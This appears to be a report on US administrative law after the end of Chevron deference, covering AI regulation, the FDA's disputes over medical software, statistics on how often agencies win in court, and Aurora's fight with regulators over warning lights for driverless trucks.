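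Courts give an agency's view more or less weight depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. The *Loper Bright* majority added that an agency's reading of a statute may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

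An agency that applies an old statute to AI usually cannot claim that its reading dates from the statute's enactment. The FCC's ruling on AI voices, for example, came 33 years after the statute. The agency can make a stronger case on expertise, such as by explaining how voice cloning works and why a person who answers the phone cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one.

Agencies may also find it harder to show that they have interpreted a law consistently. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the protection that kept presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies at will. Caputo treats this ruling and *Loper Bright* as parts of one effort to make government easier to understand and hold to account. But the two could conflict, because judges have less reason to respect an agency's interpretation if it changes after each election.

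An agency can win without deference. A solar project in Montana had panels that could produce 160 megawatts, but its equipment could send only 80 to the grid. Federal law gives certain benefits to plants with a capacity of up to 80 megawatts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decided that the project qualified. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., first upheld the agency's reading of the law as reasonable under *Chevron*. It had to reconsider the case, and in September 2025 it held that the reading was "the best view of the statute", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed *Chevron*.

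### What the ruling leaves alone

*Loper Bright* applies to questions of law. Judges still review an agency's findings of fact leniently, and they still uphold a policy choice that Congress left to the agency if the agency gave a reasoned explanation. Suppose the FDA refuses to clear a tumour-detection program because it misses too many tumours. The court decides for itself whether the program is a "device", because that is a question of law. But whether it misses too many tumours depends on evidence and on the agency's judgment of acceptable risk, and a court will rarely substitute its own view on either.

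The Court has even told judges to be more deferential on some matters. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a railway case, it held that courts should give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental reviews.

*Loper Bright* also left in place the separate practice of deferring to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules, which the Court had narrowed but declined to end in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). *Kisor* would apply to much of any dispute over whether FMCSA's rules require a human driver, because the agency would be interpreting its own rules. A court defers under *Kisor* only if the rule is still truly ambiguous after the judge has used every ordinary tool of interpretation, and only if the agency's reading is official, considered and based on its expertise.

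The line between law and fact can be blurry. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's decision that newspaper sellers were "employees". The *Loper Bright* majority explained the deference by describing the Board's decision as closely tied to facts. Kagan would have been glad if that meant judges could still defer on how a statutory term applies to particular facts, but she suspected that the majority did not intend it. Many disputes about AI mix law and fact in this way, such as whether a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms is "intended" for diagnosis.

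### The dissent and the majority's answer

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that many questions that look like interpretation really call for technical knowledge or a choice between policies. Her examples included a statute that covers "proteins", which requires somebody to decide whether a certain chain of amino acids is one, and an order from Congress to restore "the natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, which requires somebody to decide how many aircraft may fly over it. She reasoned that Congress knows its statutes will contain such gaps and would generally want an expert agency to fill them.

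Justice Kagan included AI among her examples of what courts would now control, asking, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Her list also covered climate change, health care and finance. She had made a similar point at the oral argument in January 2024, when she doubted Congress's ability to see ahead on AI. Brookings' *As technology races forward*, which discusses the effect on AI, also quotes her remark that "we really don't know about these things", but that remark comes from a separate case.

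The majority answered that an ambiguity in a statute does not delegate the decision to the agency, since Congress may have overlooked the question or failed to find clear words. It also rejected the argument that judges would lack the technical knowledge they need. Judges have always handled technical statutes, with help from the parties, from outside experts who file briefs and from the agency itself. If Congress wants the agency to decide, it can write that into the statute.

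The two sides also disagreed about stability. Roberts objected that *Chevron* let agencies change their readings at will, which left the public in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". Kagan cited research finding that judges who used the *Chevron* steps agreed with one another more often and were less influenced by their politics. Roberts replied that the agreement was hardly surprising, because judges who reach a step that favours the agency tend to agree that the agency wins.

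For AI, much depends on whether Congress acts. The majority's answer works well for future statutes, because their drafters can use wording that delegates authority to agencies. It works less well for the older statutes that agencies now apply to AI, whose drafters had no reason to delegate choices about a technology they could not foresee. Congress may also have deliberately left gaps in statutes it passed between 1984 and 2024, expecting agencies to fill them under *Chevron*.

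Not everyone thinks the ruling transferred much power. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, calls it an "expressive act" by which the Court declared its independence from the executive branch. How often agencies have lost since the ruling depends on which cases one counts.

### The major questions doctrine

When an agency claims a very important power, a plausible reading of the statute may not be enough, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress.

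The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits for existing power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had traditionally based such limits on what a plant could do to run more cleanly, but in 2015 it based them partly on moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court rejected this 6–3, stressing that the EPA had found a new and far-reaching power in an old, little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

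One effect of the major questions doctrine under *Chevron* was to deny the agency deference. Agencies no longer get that deference, so the doctrine now matters only if it requires more than the best reading of the statute. The justices disagree on whether it does. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly, which protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sees it as closer to common sense about how Congress normally grants important powers.

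The Court returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from most countries under a 1977 emergency statute that lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property. The Court held 6–3 that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough to reject the tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito, arguing that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs.

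Gorsuch accused the three liberal justices of reading the tariff statute more strictly than the statutes behind earlier regulatory programmes. Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, a newsletter on the Supreme Court, sided with Kagan because the statutes differ in their verbs, objects and context. Given this split, companies that sue in a similar case could count on three votes at most if they relied on the major questions doctrine alone, so they would also need a good argument from the text.

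### Would licensing AI models be a major question?

Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing rule for frontier models would trigger the doctrine. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that no agency has specific authority over what AI models can do. Agencies such as the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate some uses of AI, but not the general models behind them.

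The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 reporting requirement, would be a weak basis for licensing. Mark and Scher read it as a law for securing supplies the country needs, for example by putting the government's orders ahead of private ones or by preventing hoarding. They doubt that it lets the government hold a product back. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are also a poor fit for rules on scarce materials because anyone who has them can copy them.

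Their conclusion seems right for licensing under existing statutes. A licensing rule would closely resemble the rule in *West Virginia*, since an agency would be claiming a new power over a major industry under an old statute written for another purpose. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models in 2023, but Congress did not adopt it. A court could count that against an agency that tried to create one on its own.

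A duty to report training runs would be easier to defend, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government collect information. Rulings on limits that an agency justifies by foreign threats are harder to predict. Three justices would probably not apply the major questions doctrine to such limits, and the three liberal justices might judge them by ordinary statutory interpretation, as they judged the tariffs.

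Mark and Scher think that the text of a new statute must make clear that the agency has the power to restrict the release of models, but that Congress could let the agency choose the particular restrictions.

### Two disputes over the word "device"

The FDA's power over medical AI depends on the statutory definition of "device". The definition lists items from instruments, apparatus and machines to any "other similar or related article", if the item is intended for uses such as diagnosis or treatment. Two disputes about the word show how much the FDA's authority depends on the statute's wording.

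**Laboratory-developed tests.** Many hospitals and laboratories design their own diagnostic tests and run them in-house. Since the 1990s the FDA had claimed the power to regulate these tests as devices but had mostly chosen not to use it. In May 2024, weeks before *Loper Bright*, it issued a rule to phase out this policy over four years. The rule amended the FDA's definition of diagnostic products to cover them "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency estimated that the change would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories.

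Laboratories sued in Texas, and Judge Sean Jordan cancelled the rule on March 31, 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. He read "device" to mean a physical product. In his view, a laboratory test is a professional service in which trained staff use such products, and the FDA may regulate the products but not the service. He also relied on a 1988 statute in which Congress created a separate system for overseeing laboratories, run by the agency in charge of Medicare. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA formally restored the old definition.

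Under *Chevron*, the FDA could have argued that "device" is ambiguous and that its reading was reasonable, though it might still have lost because the judge found the statute clear. Without deference, the FDA had to show that its reading was the best one. Its history did not help, because it had first claimed the power long after Congress wrote the modern definition in 1976, and its policy of not enforcing that claim was weak evidence that the claim was right. Congress also had not authorized the FDA to define "device" itself.

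The ruling may protect some AI tools. A hospital laboratory that builds a model to interpret its own genetic tests could argue that the model is part of a professional service. Software sold as a separate product is in a different position because Congress has legislated on software directly, though one could argue that it is not a physical article either.

**Clinical decision software.** In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the definition of "device". One exclusion is for software that supports the decisions of health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet these conditions:

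- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that collects such data.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- Its purpose is also to support a health professional, or give one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on them.

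A program that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows a doctor the treatment options and their sources is therefore not a device. A program that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan does not qualify for this exclusion, however well it explains its results, because it analyses an image. Deference to the FDA would make little difference in either case. The exclusions also support the FDA's general claim to authority over software, because Congress would not have needed to exclude some kinds if no software could be a device.

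The hard cases arise when Congress used a standard instead of a category. A large language model might recommend a drug and give convincing reasons that may not be the actual basis for its recommendation. Whether the doctor can "independently review the basis" then depends partly on how the model works, and a court may well listen to the FDA on that question.

The FDA has also changed its position on part of the exclusion. In 2022 guidance, it said that software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, falls outside the exclusion. Software companies objected that Congress had written no such condition. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would not enforce the device requirements against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. A judge asked to follow either version could give it less weight because of the change.

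In the same provision, Congress gave the FDA some discretion. The agency can regulate excluded decision software if it finds that the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must first publish a proposed order with its reasons and take comments. Because Congress expressly left this finding to the FDA, a company challenging such an order would gain little from arguing about the meaning of "device" and would have to dispute the evidence and the agency's reasoning.

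## How often agencies have lost since Chevron ended

Federal agencies have won somewhat more than half of the cases researchers have counted since *Loper Bright*. Whether this is a decline depends on how often they won before, and the main studies of the earlier period differ on that by about 13 percentage points.

### The 91 cases

The most detailed count is Goodwin and Holm's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026), from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. The paper covers 91 lower-court decisions that seriously applied some part of the new approach in its first 14 months, and sorts them by the question that decided each case. It counts an agency win when the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, although courts still struck down a few of those rules for other reasons.

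| What decided the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had left the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Best reading, with some use of the *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Best reading, without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Goodwin and Holm report 19% for the cases with clear text, but 4 out of 19 is 21%. The two best-reading rows together give 27 wins in 49 cases, or 55%. With so few cases, the small gap between them could be chance, so there is no sign that *Skidmore* respect helps agencies much. A few judges used the *Skidmore* factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its own past practice.

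The larger gaps in the table partly reflect how judges write. A judge who finds that Congress left the choice to the agency has already decided most of the case in its favour, and a judge who thinks the agency is plainly wrong will tend to write that the text is clear. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that key terms are ambiguous, since agencies win more often when a court accepts that. The advice would help only if judges decided whether the text was clear before deciding who should win, and the count cannot show that they do.

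Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer at a group that campaigned against *Chevron*, objects to treating clarity as a separate question. A judge now has to find the best reading whether or not the text is ambiguous, he notes in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). On that view, the 19 cases with clear text belong with the 49 best-reading cases, and agencies won 31 of the 68, or 46%. For a rule with no helpful precedent and no delegation behind it, 46% is a better guide than 57%.

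### What the rate was before

The usual baseline is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), which covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56.0% when it applied *Skidmore* and 38.5% when it gave the agency's view no weight.

Comparing 57% with 77.4% exaggerates the change, because courts did not apply *Chevron* to every case even when it was the law. Agencies won on 71% of all the interpretations in the study, so the drop is about 14 points. If the 91 cases are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on the 57% figure is about ten points either way.

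Agencies still win most cases in which a judge defers to them, but judges now find grounds to defer much less often. In Barnett and Walker's figures, agencies won 93.8% of the time when judges reached the second step of *Chevron*, close to the 89% they now win when a court finds delegated discretion. Of the agency interpretations to which courts applied *Chevron*, 70% reached that second step, while only 18 of Goodwin and Holm's 91 cases, or 20%, turned on delegated discretion.

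This comparison is weakened because Barnett and Walker included only decisions that cited *Chevron*. A judge who meant to reject an agency's reading could leave *Chevron* out of the opinion, and the data would then miss the agency's loss. Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities* (2026), tried to avoid this problem by starting from about 500,000 published Supreme Court and appeals court decisions since 1875. A language model picked out about 28,000 that dealt with an agency's reading of a statute, whatever precedents they cited. Two other models summarised each decision and judged who had won, and they matched law students' coding about 84% of the time.

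Agencies won 58% of these cases in the appeals courts. Stiglitz compared the years before and after *Chevron*, using periods of five to forty years. Some tests compared each judge's later decisions only with the same judge's earlier ones. Almost none of the appeals court results showed a clear effect. The agencies' win rate rose by less than one percentage point between the five years before the decision and the five years after it.

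If *Chevron* did not raise agencies' win rate, ending it should not lower the rate much. Stiglitz thinks judges have always deferred in most cases because they have little time and few staff, while the agency has a detailed record and competent lawyers. Even under *Chevron*, a judge who cared strongly about a case could rule against the agency by finding the statute clear. Stiglitz expects judges to keep deferring in most cases, with "judicial sniping" in a minority that will probably include the most important and controversial ones.

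His data stop around 2020, so they contain no *Loper Bright* cases, and an error rate of 16% can hide a modest change. He also cites an older count by Schuck and Elliott that points the other way. They found that appeals courts upheld agencies 61% of the time in 1975 and 81% in 1985, but their count covered selected months and all kinds of agency decision, including many that did not depend on a statute's meaning. The true effect of *Chevron* was probably between zero and the gap that Barnett and Walker found.

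*Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer who works on tax litigation, told a conference in January 2026 that agency win rates had held steady at around 60%. Her department defends agencies in court and has an interest in describing the law as stable, but her figure is close to Goodwin and Holm's 57%. They call 57% a fall because they compare it with an earlier rate of 70% or more, so the disagreement is mainly about how often agencies used to win.

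The two advocacy groups also disagree about what a fall in agencies' win rate would mean. Goodwin, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, calls the *Loper Bright* decision anti-democratic because unelected judges now second-guess agencies that answer to a president. Mulvey replies that the drop shows how far *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to go beyond their statutes. A win rate cannot settle this disagreement, because it does not show whether the agency interpretations that courts rejected were wrong.

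The argument resumed in October 2026, when Goodwin, Holm and a colleague argued in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026) that the ruling's main effect was to move power from the elected branches to the judiciary. Three days later, Mulvey replied in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) that the centre's dataset "hardly suggests a massive shift towards greater judicial activism".

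### New rules do worse than routine decisions

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the decisions that cited the ruling in its first six months. The government won 62.8% of these cases, excluding criminal appeals and prisoners' petitions, but results differed widely between kinds of agency action. In direct challenges to new rules, courts blocked, cancelled or sent back the rule 31 times and fully upheld it six times, so agencies lost 83.8% of the time. In cases about orders, which include permits and enforcement decisions, agencies won 54 times and lost at least in part 22 times, a success rate of 71%.

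The figure for new rules is somewhat less alarming than it looks for anyone who wants agencies to regulate AI. About half of the 31 losses were early orders that suspended a rule while the case went on. Several courts often ruled on the same rule, and Craig counted each decision. At least six of the early orders concerned the Biden administration's rules against discrimination over gender identity, and Craig thinks the courts would have blocked the schools rule even without *Loper Bright*. The challengers also chose where to sue, and every district judge on Craig's list who suspended a rule early sat in the South, Oklahoma, Missouri or Kansas.

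Some of the gap between rules and orders is probably real. Judges treated a case as a question about the limits of the agency's power 18 times when reviewing new rules, but only five times when reviewing orders. Craig's explanation is that an order usually applies a statute in the ordinary way, while a rule is more likely to take the statute in a new direction. But in the decade that Barnett and Walker studied, agencies did about equally well with rules made after public comment (72.8%) and formal decisions in individual cases (74.7%), so much of the gap in 2024 may come from the particular rules then in court.

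Agencies also tend to win more often when their reading of a statute is older. In 2003 the FCC decided that people with mobile phones could count as "residential" subscribers and join the national do-not-call list. Within three months of *Loper Bright*, three district courts considered the question again and all agreed with the FCC. One relied only on its own reading of the statute, while the other two also relied on the FCC's discretion and expertise. Craig doubts that judges would have accepted the reading so readily if the FCC had first adopted it in 2024. Barnett and Walker's figures support that doubt. Agencies won 82.3% of the time with long-standing readings, 65.9% with new ones, and 59.8% with ones that contradicted their earlier position.

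### Why win rates mislead

Agencies write rules with the courts in mind, so a change in the law can alter the rules more than it alters the win rate. Stiglitz shows this with a simple model. Each possible reading of a statute has a score from 0 (very cautious) to 1 (very bold). Each judge rejects readings above a certain score, and the judges' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a reading that scores 0.6 has a 40% chance of winning. The agency prefers bold readings but gets nothing if it loses, so it picks the score that maximizes boldness times the chance of winning. That score is 0.5, which wins half the time.

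Now suppose that deference makes every judge accept readings up to 0.2 beyond his or her own limit. The agency's best choice rises to 0.6, and it wins 60% of the time. If deference then ends, the following happens:

1. The readings that the agency has already adopted still score 0.6, and they now win only 40% of the time.
2. The agency learns to write more cautiously, at 0.5, and its win rate recovers to 50%.

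The judges are equally strict at both stages. The numbers are only an illustration, but agencies did write most of the new rules in Craig's count while *Chevron* was still law, so those rules belong to the first stage. If agencies win more often in the next few years, it may be because they are attempting less.

Agencies already seem to be adjusting. A Treasury lawyer told the same tax conference that the department now explains its legal authority at the start of its published rules. An agency can also use the end of *Chevron* to loosen a limit. *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is relying on it for one of its biggest environmental rollbacks. If a court upholds that change, it will count as an agency win, just as a ruling upholding a strict rule would.

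Challengers have also changed the claims they bring. After *Loper Bright*, federal prisoners, often without a lawyer, cited it to claim credits towards early release. Judges rejected many of these claims quickly, and weak claims like these raise the government's win rate. The win rate can also leave out strong claims, because an agency may give way before judgment, as one did in Aurora's suit over warning lights.

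Stiglitz thinks such gaps are small because he assumes that someone challenges about 80% of the readings that matter, a figure that goes back to an internal review at the Environmental Protection Agency. Yet only about a fifth of the major federal rules issued between 1996 and January 2021 went to court. It is hard to know how the rest would have fared in court.

The mix of subjects also matters. Many of the decisions in Craig's count are deportation cases or claims for social security and veterans' benefits. A student thesis at Ohio State University, *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies* (2025), compared 173 cases from before and after the ruling and found that agencies' win rate had risen by 8.5%. The largest group was 45 cases from the board that hears immigration appeals, whose win rate rose by 14.6%. The dataset is small, but it shows that the choice of cases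 can easily reverse the result.

A win rate also counts every case equally, so the Texas ruling against the FDA's rule on laboratory tests would weigh as much as a ruling on one person's deportation.

### What this means for AI rules

None of these studies reports a separate figure for AI, so any estimate has to come from similar cases. For a new AI rule issued under an old statute that delegates no specific authority, the most relevant figures are the 46% for cases that turned on a statute's meaning alone and Craig's much lower figure for new rules. Even odds for the agency would be a slightly generous guess. The odds are probably worse if the rule costs large companies a great deal, because they can pay for good lawyers and look for a favourable court, and because the rule may fall into the controversial minority where Stiglitz expects judges to resist.

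An agency is in a much better position when its statute clearly delegates the choice to it, but the 89% applies only after a court has agreed that Congress did so. Past results also varied a lot between agencies. In Barnett and Walker's study, the FCC won 82.5% of the time, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would deal with AI in hiring, won 42.9%. Those figures come from disputes that didn't involve AI, at a time when *Chevron* was in force, so they are a weak guide to either agency's prospects now.

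Most disputes over refused exemptions fall outside these counts because they rarely depend on what a statute means. Craig's 71% for orders is the closest figure, though it combines permits with deportations and many other matters.

The counts also leave out rules that agencies never issue. If officials drop a proposed AI safety rule because their lawyers expect to lose in court, there is no case to count, and the agency's win rate may even go up.

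## Suing over a refused exemption

Aurora sued FMCSA for refusing to allow warning lights in place of triangles. The suit ended before a judge ruled, but both sides explained their reasons in enough detail to show who had the better case.

### What Aurora and Waymo asked for

The triangle rule requires the driver to put one device about 10 feet behind the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead of it, according to Land Line's *Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation* (2025). The positions differ near a curve or the crest of a hill, where approaching drivers might otherwise see the devices too late.

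In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked FMCSA for a five-year exemption for trucks with Level 4 automation, which drive themselves within set conditions and need no human to take over. Instead of warning triangles, the trucks would have amber lights on the cab, above the upper edge of the side mirrors, that flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. At least one light would face backwards on each side, and at least one would face forwards. The companies wanted the exemption to cover "similarly situated companies" nationwide and to allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

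Under the safety test for exemptions, FMCSA had to refuse an exemption if the evidence left open whether the lights would likely be as safe as the triangles. In *230403 Warning Triangle Exemption Petition FMCSA* (2023), a letter supporting the companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted that they had to prove their case with extensive data.

### The two studies

The companies sent FMCSA two studies from 2022. Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for one, and Aurora ran the other itself. The table draws on the account FMCSA gave when it refused the request.

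| | Virginia Tech study | Aurora study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Closed test track in Virginia | Interstate 45 in Texas |
| Drivers | 48 participants, half by day and half at night | Over 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers knew nothing of the study |
| Position of the truck | On the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve | On the right shoulder of a straight road, a left curve, a right curve, or beyond a hill crest |
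| What the researchers measured | Whether drivers noticed and recognised the truck and responded properly | Whether drivers reacted, at what distance, and how much room they gave the truck |
| Better for the lights | Participants preferred them for showing that a truck was there | Response 2.75% higher than for triangles overall |
| Worse for the lights | After the curve by day, 9 of 12 drivers noticed the truck, against 12 of 12 with triangles | Lower response than for triangles in 5 of 8 combinations of road and daylight |

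Neither team tested a stopped truck with no warning device beyond its hazard lights. This is the most serious gap, because drivers may slow down or change lanes for any stopped truck they see. If they do, warning lights and triangles would score about the same even if neither made any difference.

The test was also small. Aurora showed each device for eight minutes in each of the eight combinations, for a total of 64 minutes of flashing lights. FMCSA described the result on the Virginia curve as significantly worse for the lights, but that result rests on misses by three drivers. If the two devices worked equally well, all three misses would occur with the lights by chance about one time in nine. This is too weak to prove that the lights are worse on curves, but a test this small also could not have proved that they are as good. The companies needed a positive finding, so the uncertainty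 counted against them.

### The objections and the refusal

Unions, safety groups and owner-drivers criticized the studies and the breadth of the request. The Amalgamated Transit Union pointed out that nobody had tested the lights around blind corners, on a truck lying on its side, or after a fire or an electrical fault. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), argued that triangles and flares do not depend on systems that can fail. Greg Regan, head of the AFL-CIO's transport unions' department, accused the companies of a "single-minded effort to decrease the number of jobs", according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Regan's objection was irrelevant to the legal test, which concerns only safety.

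The companies sent a two-and-a-half-page answer in April 2023, with no new data. They argued that the lights could draw on two separate power supplies and would come on immediately, whereas a driver has ten minutes to put out triangles. Waymo left trucking that July to concentrate on robotaxis.

FMCSA published its refusal on December 27, 2024. Its main reasons were these:

- The description of the lights was too loose for the agency to judge them or to monitor them later.
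- The studies did not separate drivers' reactions to the lights from their reactions to the truck.
- The researchers had tested few kinds of curve and had not reported the weather. They had also left out trailers of different heights, some of which could hide a light on the cab.
- People had switched on the lights in both studies, so nothing showed that an automated truck would do so correctly and on time.
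- The exemption would have covered an unknown number of companies and trucks.

The agency also argued that drivers must be able to see a light on the cab from farther away than a triangle to get the same warning, because the triangle stands well behind the truck while the light is in front of the trailer. With a 53-foot trailer, the difference is at least 150 feet, or about a second and a half at 65 mph.

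FMCSA left room for a narrower exemption request that named the companies, limited the locations and defined the lights more clearly. On January 10, 2025, Aurora instead asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the refusal.

### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

Aurora's petition rested on the APA's ban on arbitrary or capricious decisions. The leading case on that ban is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach. NHTSA, under the new Reagan administration, then dropped the whole requirement because it doubted that such belts would save many lives.

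The Supreme Court unanimously found this arbitrary, because NHTSA had not even considered requiring airbags alone. Five of the nine justices also thought it had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. Under *State Farm*, an agency must look at the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. A court will normally overturn the decision if the agency did any of these things:

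1. It relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider.
2. It entirely ignored an important part of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
4. Its conclusion is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion can account for it.

The judges do not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They consider only the reasons the agency gave when it refused the exemption, so government lawyers cannot replace a poor explanation with a better one in court.

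None of this depended on *Chevron*, and *Loper Bright* did not help Aurora, because the company and FMCSA agreed on what the statute required and disagreed only on whether the evidence met that requirement.

### How the arguments stand up

Aurora argued that FMCSA had demanded a kind of proof that the agency had never had for its own rule. In January 2025 the agency announced a test-track study, with 256 drivers, of whether warning devices affect how people drive near a stopped truck. It conceded that it had "never conducted experimental research" on the subject, and Aurora quoted that passage in its petition, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking’s triangle-shaped problem goes to court*. Aurora added that regulators had no data on the benefit of triangles when they adopted the rule in 1972.

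This is a good argument for changing the rule, but a weaker one for an exemption. The statute requires a comparison between the lights and the triangles, and it is hard to show that the lights do as much good when nobody knows how much good the triangles do. Aurora could reply that the agency had no basis for treating the triangles as the safer choice, and ignored an important part of the problem by not discussing whether they work. Government lawyers could have objected that the agency announced its study after the refusal, so the study was outside the record that a court reviews.

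Aurora also complained that FMCSA had not asked it a single question in nearly two years. The company's petition, which Guthrie's *Aurora files suit against USDOT over rejection of cab-mounted warning beacons* quotes at length, described such questions as "allowed under the law", which does not mean they were required. Agencies also don't usually have to fill gaps in the evidence themselves, since the Supreme Court unanimously held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the APA imposes no general duty on them to carry out or commission their own studies.

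Aurora claimed that both studies found the lights at least as effective as triangles. FMCSA had answered this claim in detail, discussing individual tables in the studies. Judges seldom overrule an agency on technical evidence it has examined this closely, and its criticism of the missing baseline was fair.

Aurora had a stronger argument about the risk to people on foot. Drivers have to walk along the highway to set out warning triangles, and some have died doing it. FMCSA agreed that lights could protect drivers but set the point aside because the companies had asked for an exemption only for trucks with no driver aboard or with a driver aboard for testing. The companies had themselves written that the exemption would affect no human drivers.

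Later events showed that this view was too narrow. Aurora launched driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 without an exemption. When Land Line asked how it would follow the triangle rule, Aurora said its trucks were often about ten minutes apart and some had people in them, so a person from another truck could often reach a stopped one and set out the triangles. Because the exemption was refused, a person still had to walk on the roadside, and the truck had no lights or triangles until that person arrived. Aurora would have had trouble using this in court because it happened after the decision.

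*State Farm* suggests another argument. NHTSA lost that case because it cancelled a requirement without considering an obvious narrower option, and FMCSA likewise refused the whole request without discussing whether strict conditions could fix the request's defects. FMCSA could have specified the height and brightness of the lights, required backup power and limited the exemption to Aurora. It would have answered that the statute requires the applicant to propose the safeguards, and that the agency had invited a narrower application.

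FMCSA would probably have won, because its reasons were specific and it only had to show that Aurora's evidence fell short. If Aurora had won, it would most likely have gotten only a new decision from the agency.

### From waiver to exemption

The government defended the refusal until October 2025, when FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver. To grant either a waiver or an exemption, the agency must find that safety will likely be at least as high as under the rule, but the two differ in most other ways.

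| | Waiver | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term | Three months | Five years, renewable |
| Public comment | Not required | Required |
| Intended use | Unique events, limited in scope | Continuing operations |
| Aurora's permission | Four in a row, from October 10, 2025 | October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031 |

FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set many of the details that the companies had left open. The lights had to be amber, at least 100 inches from the ground and below the top of the cab, with redundant power. They had to start flashing within ten minutes and continue until the truck moved or somebody recovered it. Trucks had to run mainly on Interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies had to report any crash involving a stopped truck within five days, and afterwards report mileage, each use of the lights and any malfunction.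 During the waiver, states could not enforce conflicting laws against interstate trucks operating under it.

These conditions addressed the agency's complaints about vague equipment descriptions, power failure and monitoring. They did not address the missing baseline, and they dealt with the problem of curves only by favouring Interstates. Although the breadth of the request had been a main reason for the refusal ten months earlier, the waiver also covered any other company with Level 4 trucks if it notified FMCSA and certified that it would comply, as Kodiak did.

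FMCSA had promised to reissue the waiver every three months unless a problem arose, and it did so in January, April and July 2026. Congress gave the agency its waiver power for unique events, so four consecutive waivers for everyday freight are hard to justify. A union could have argued that the agency was avoiding the public comment that an exemption requires.

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in the meantime, and FMCSA published the request in April 2026. Aurora relied on the same two studies from 2022 and on its first three months under the waiver. In those months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the lights for nearly ten hours in total, without a fault or a crash while stopped. This is encouraging but proves little, because by the usual statistical rule, ten hours without a crash cannot rule out a rate as high as one every three or four hours. Aurora had 109 heavy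 trucks at the time and expected to have thousands under the exemption within five years.

FMCSA granted the exemption in October, less than six months after publishing the request. According to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026), the agency found that the studies, data and stricter conditions were now enough. The lights must now come on within five minutes, and operators must report every year. OOIDA objected again that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. This time the agency stressed that the lights spare people from walking into traffic, a benefit it had set aside in 2024.

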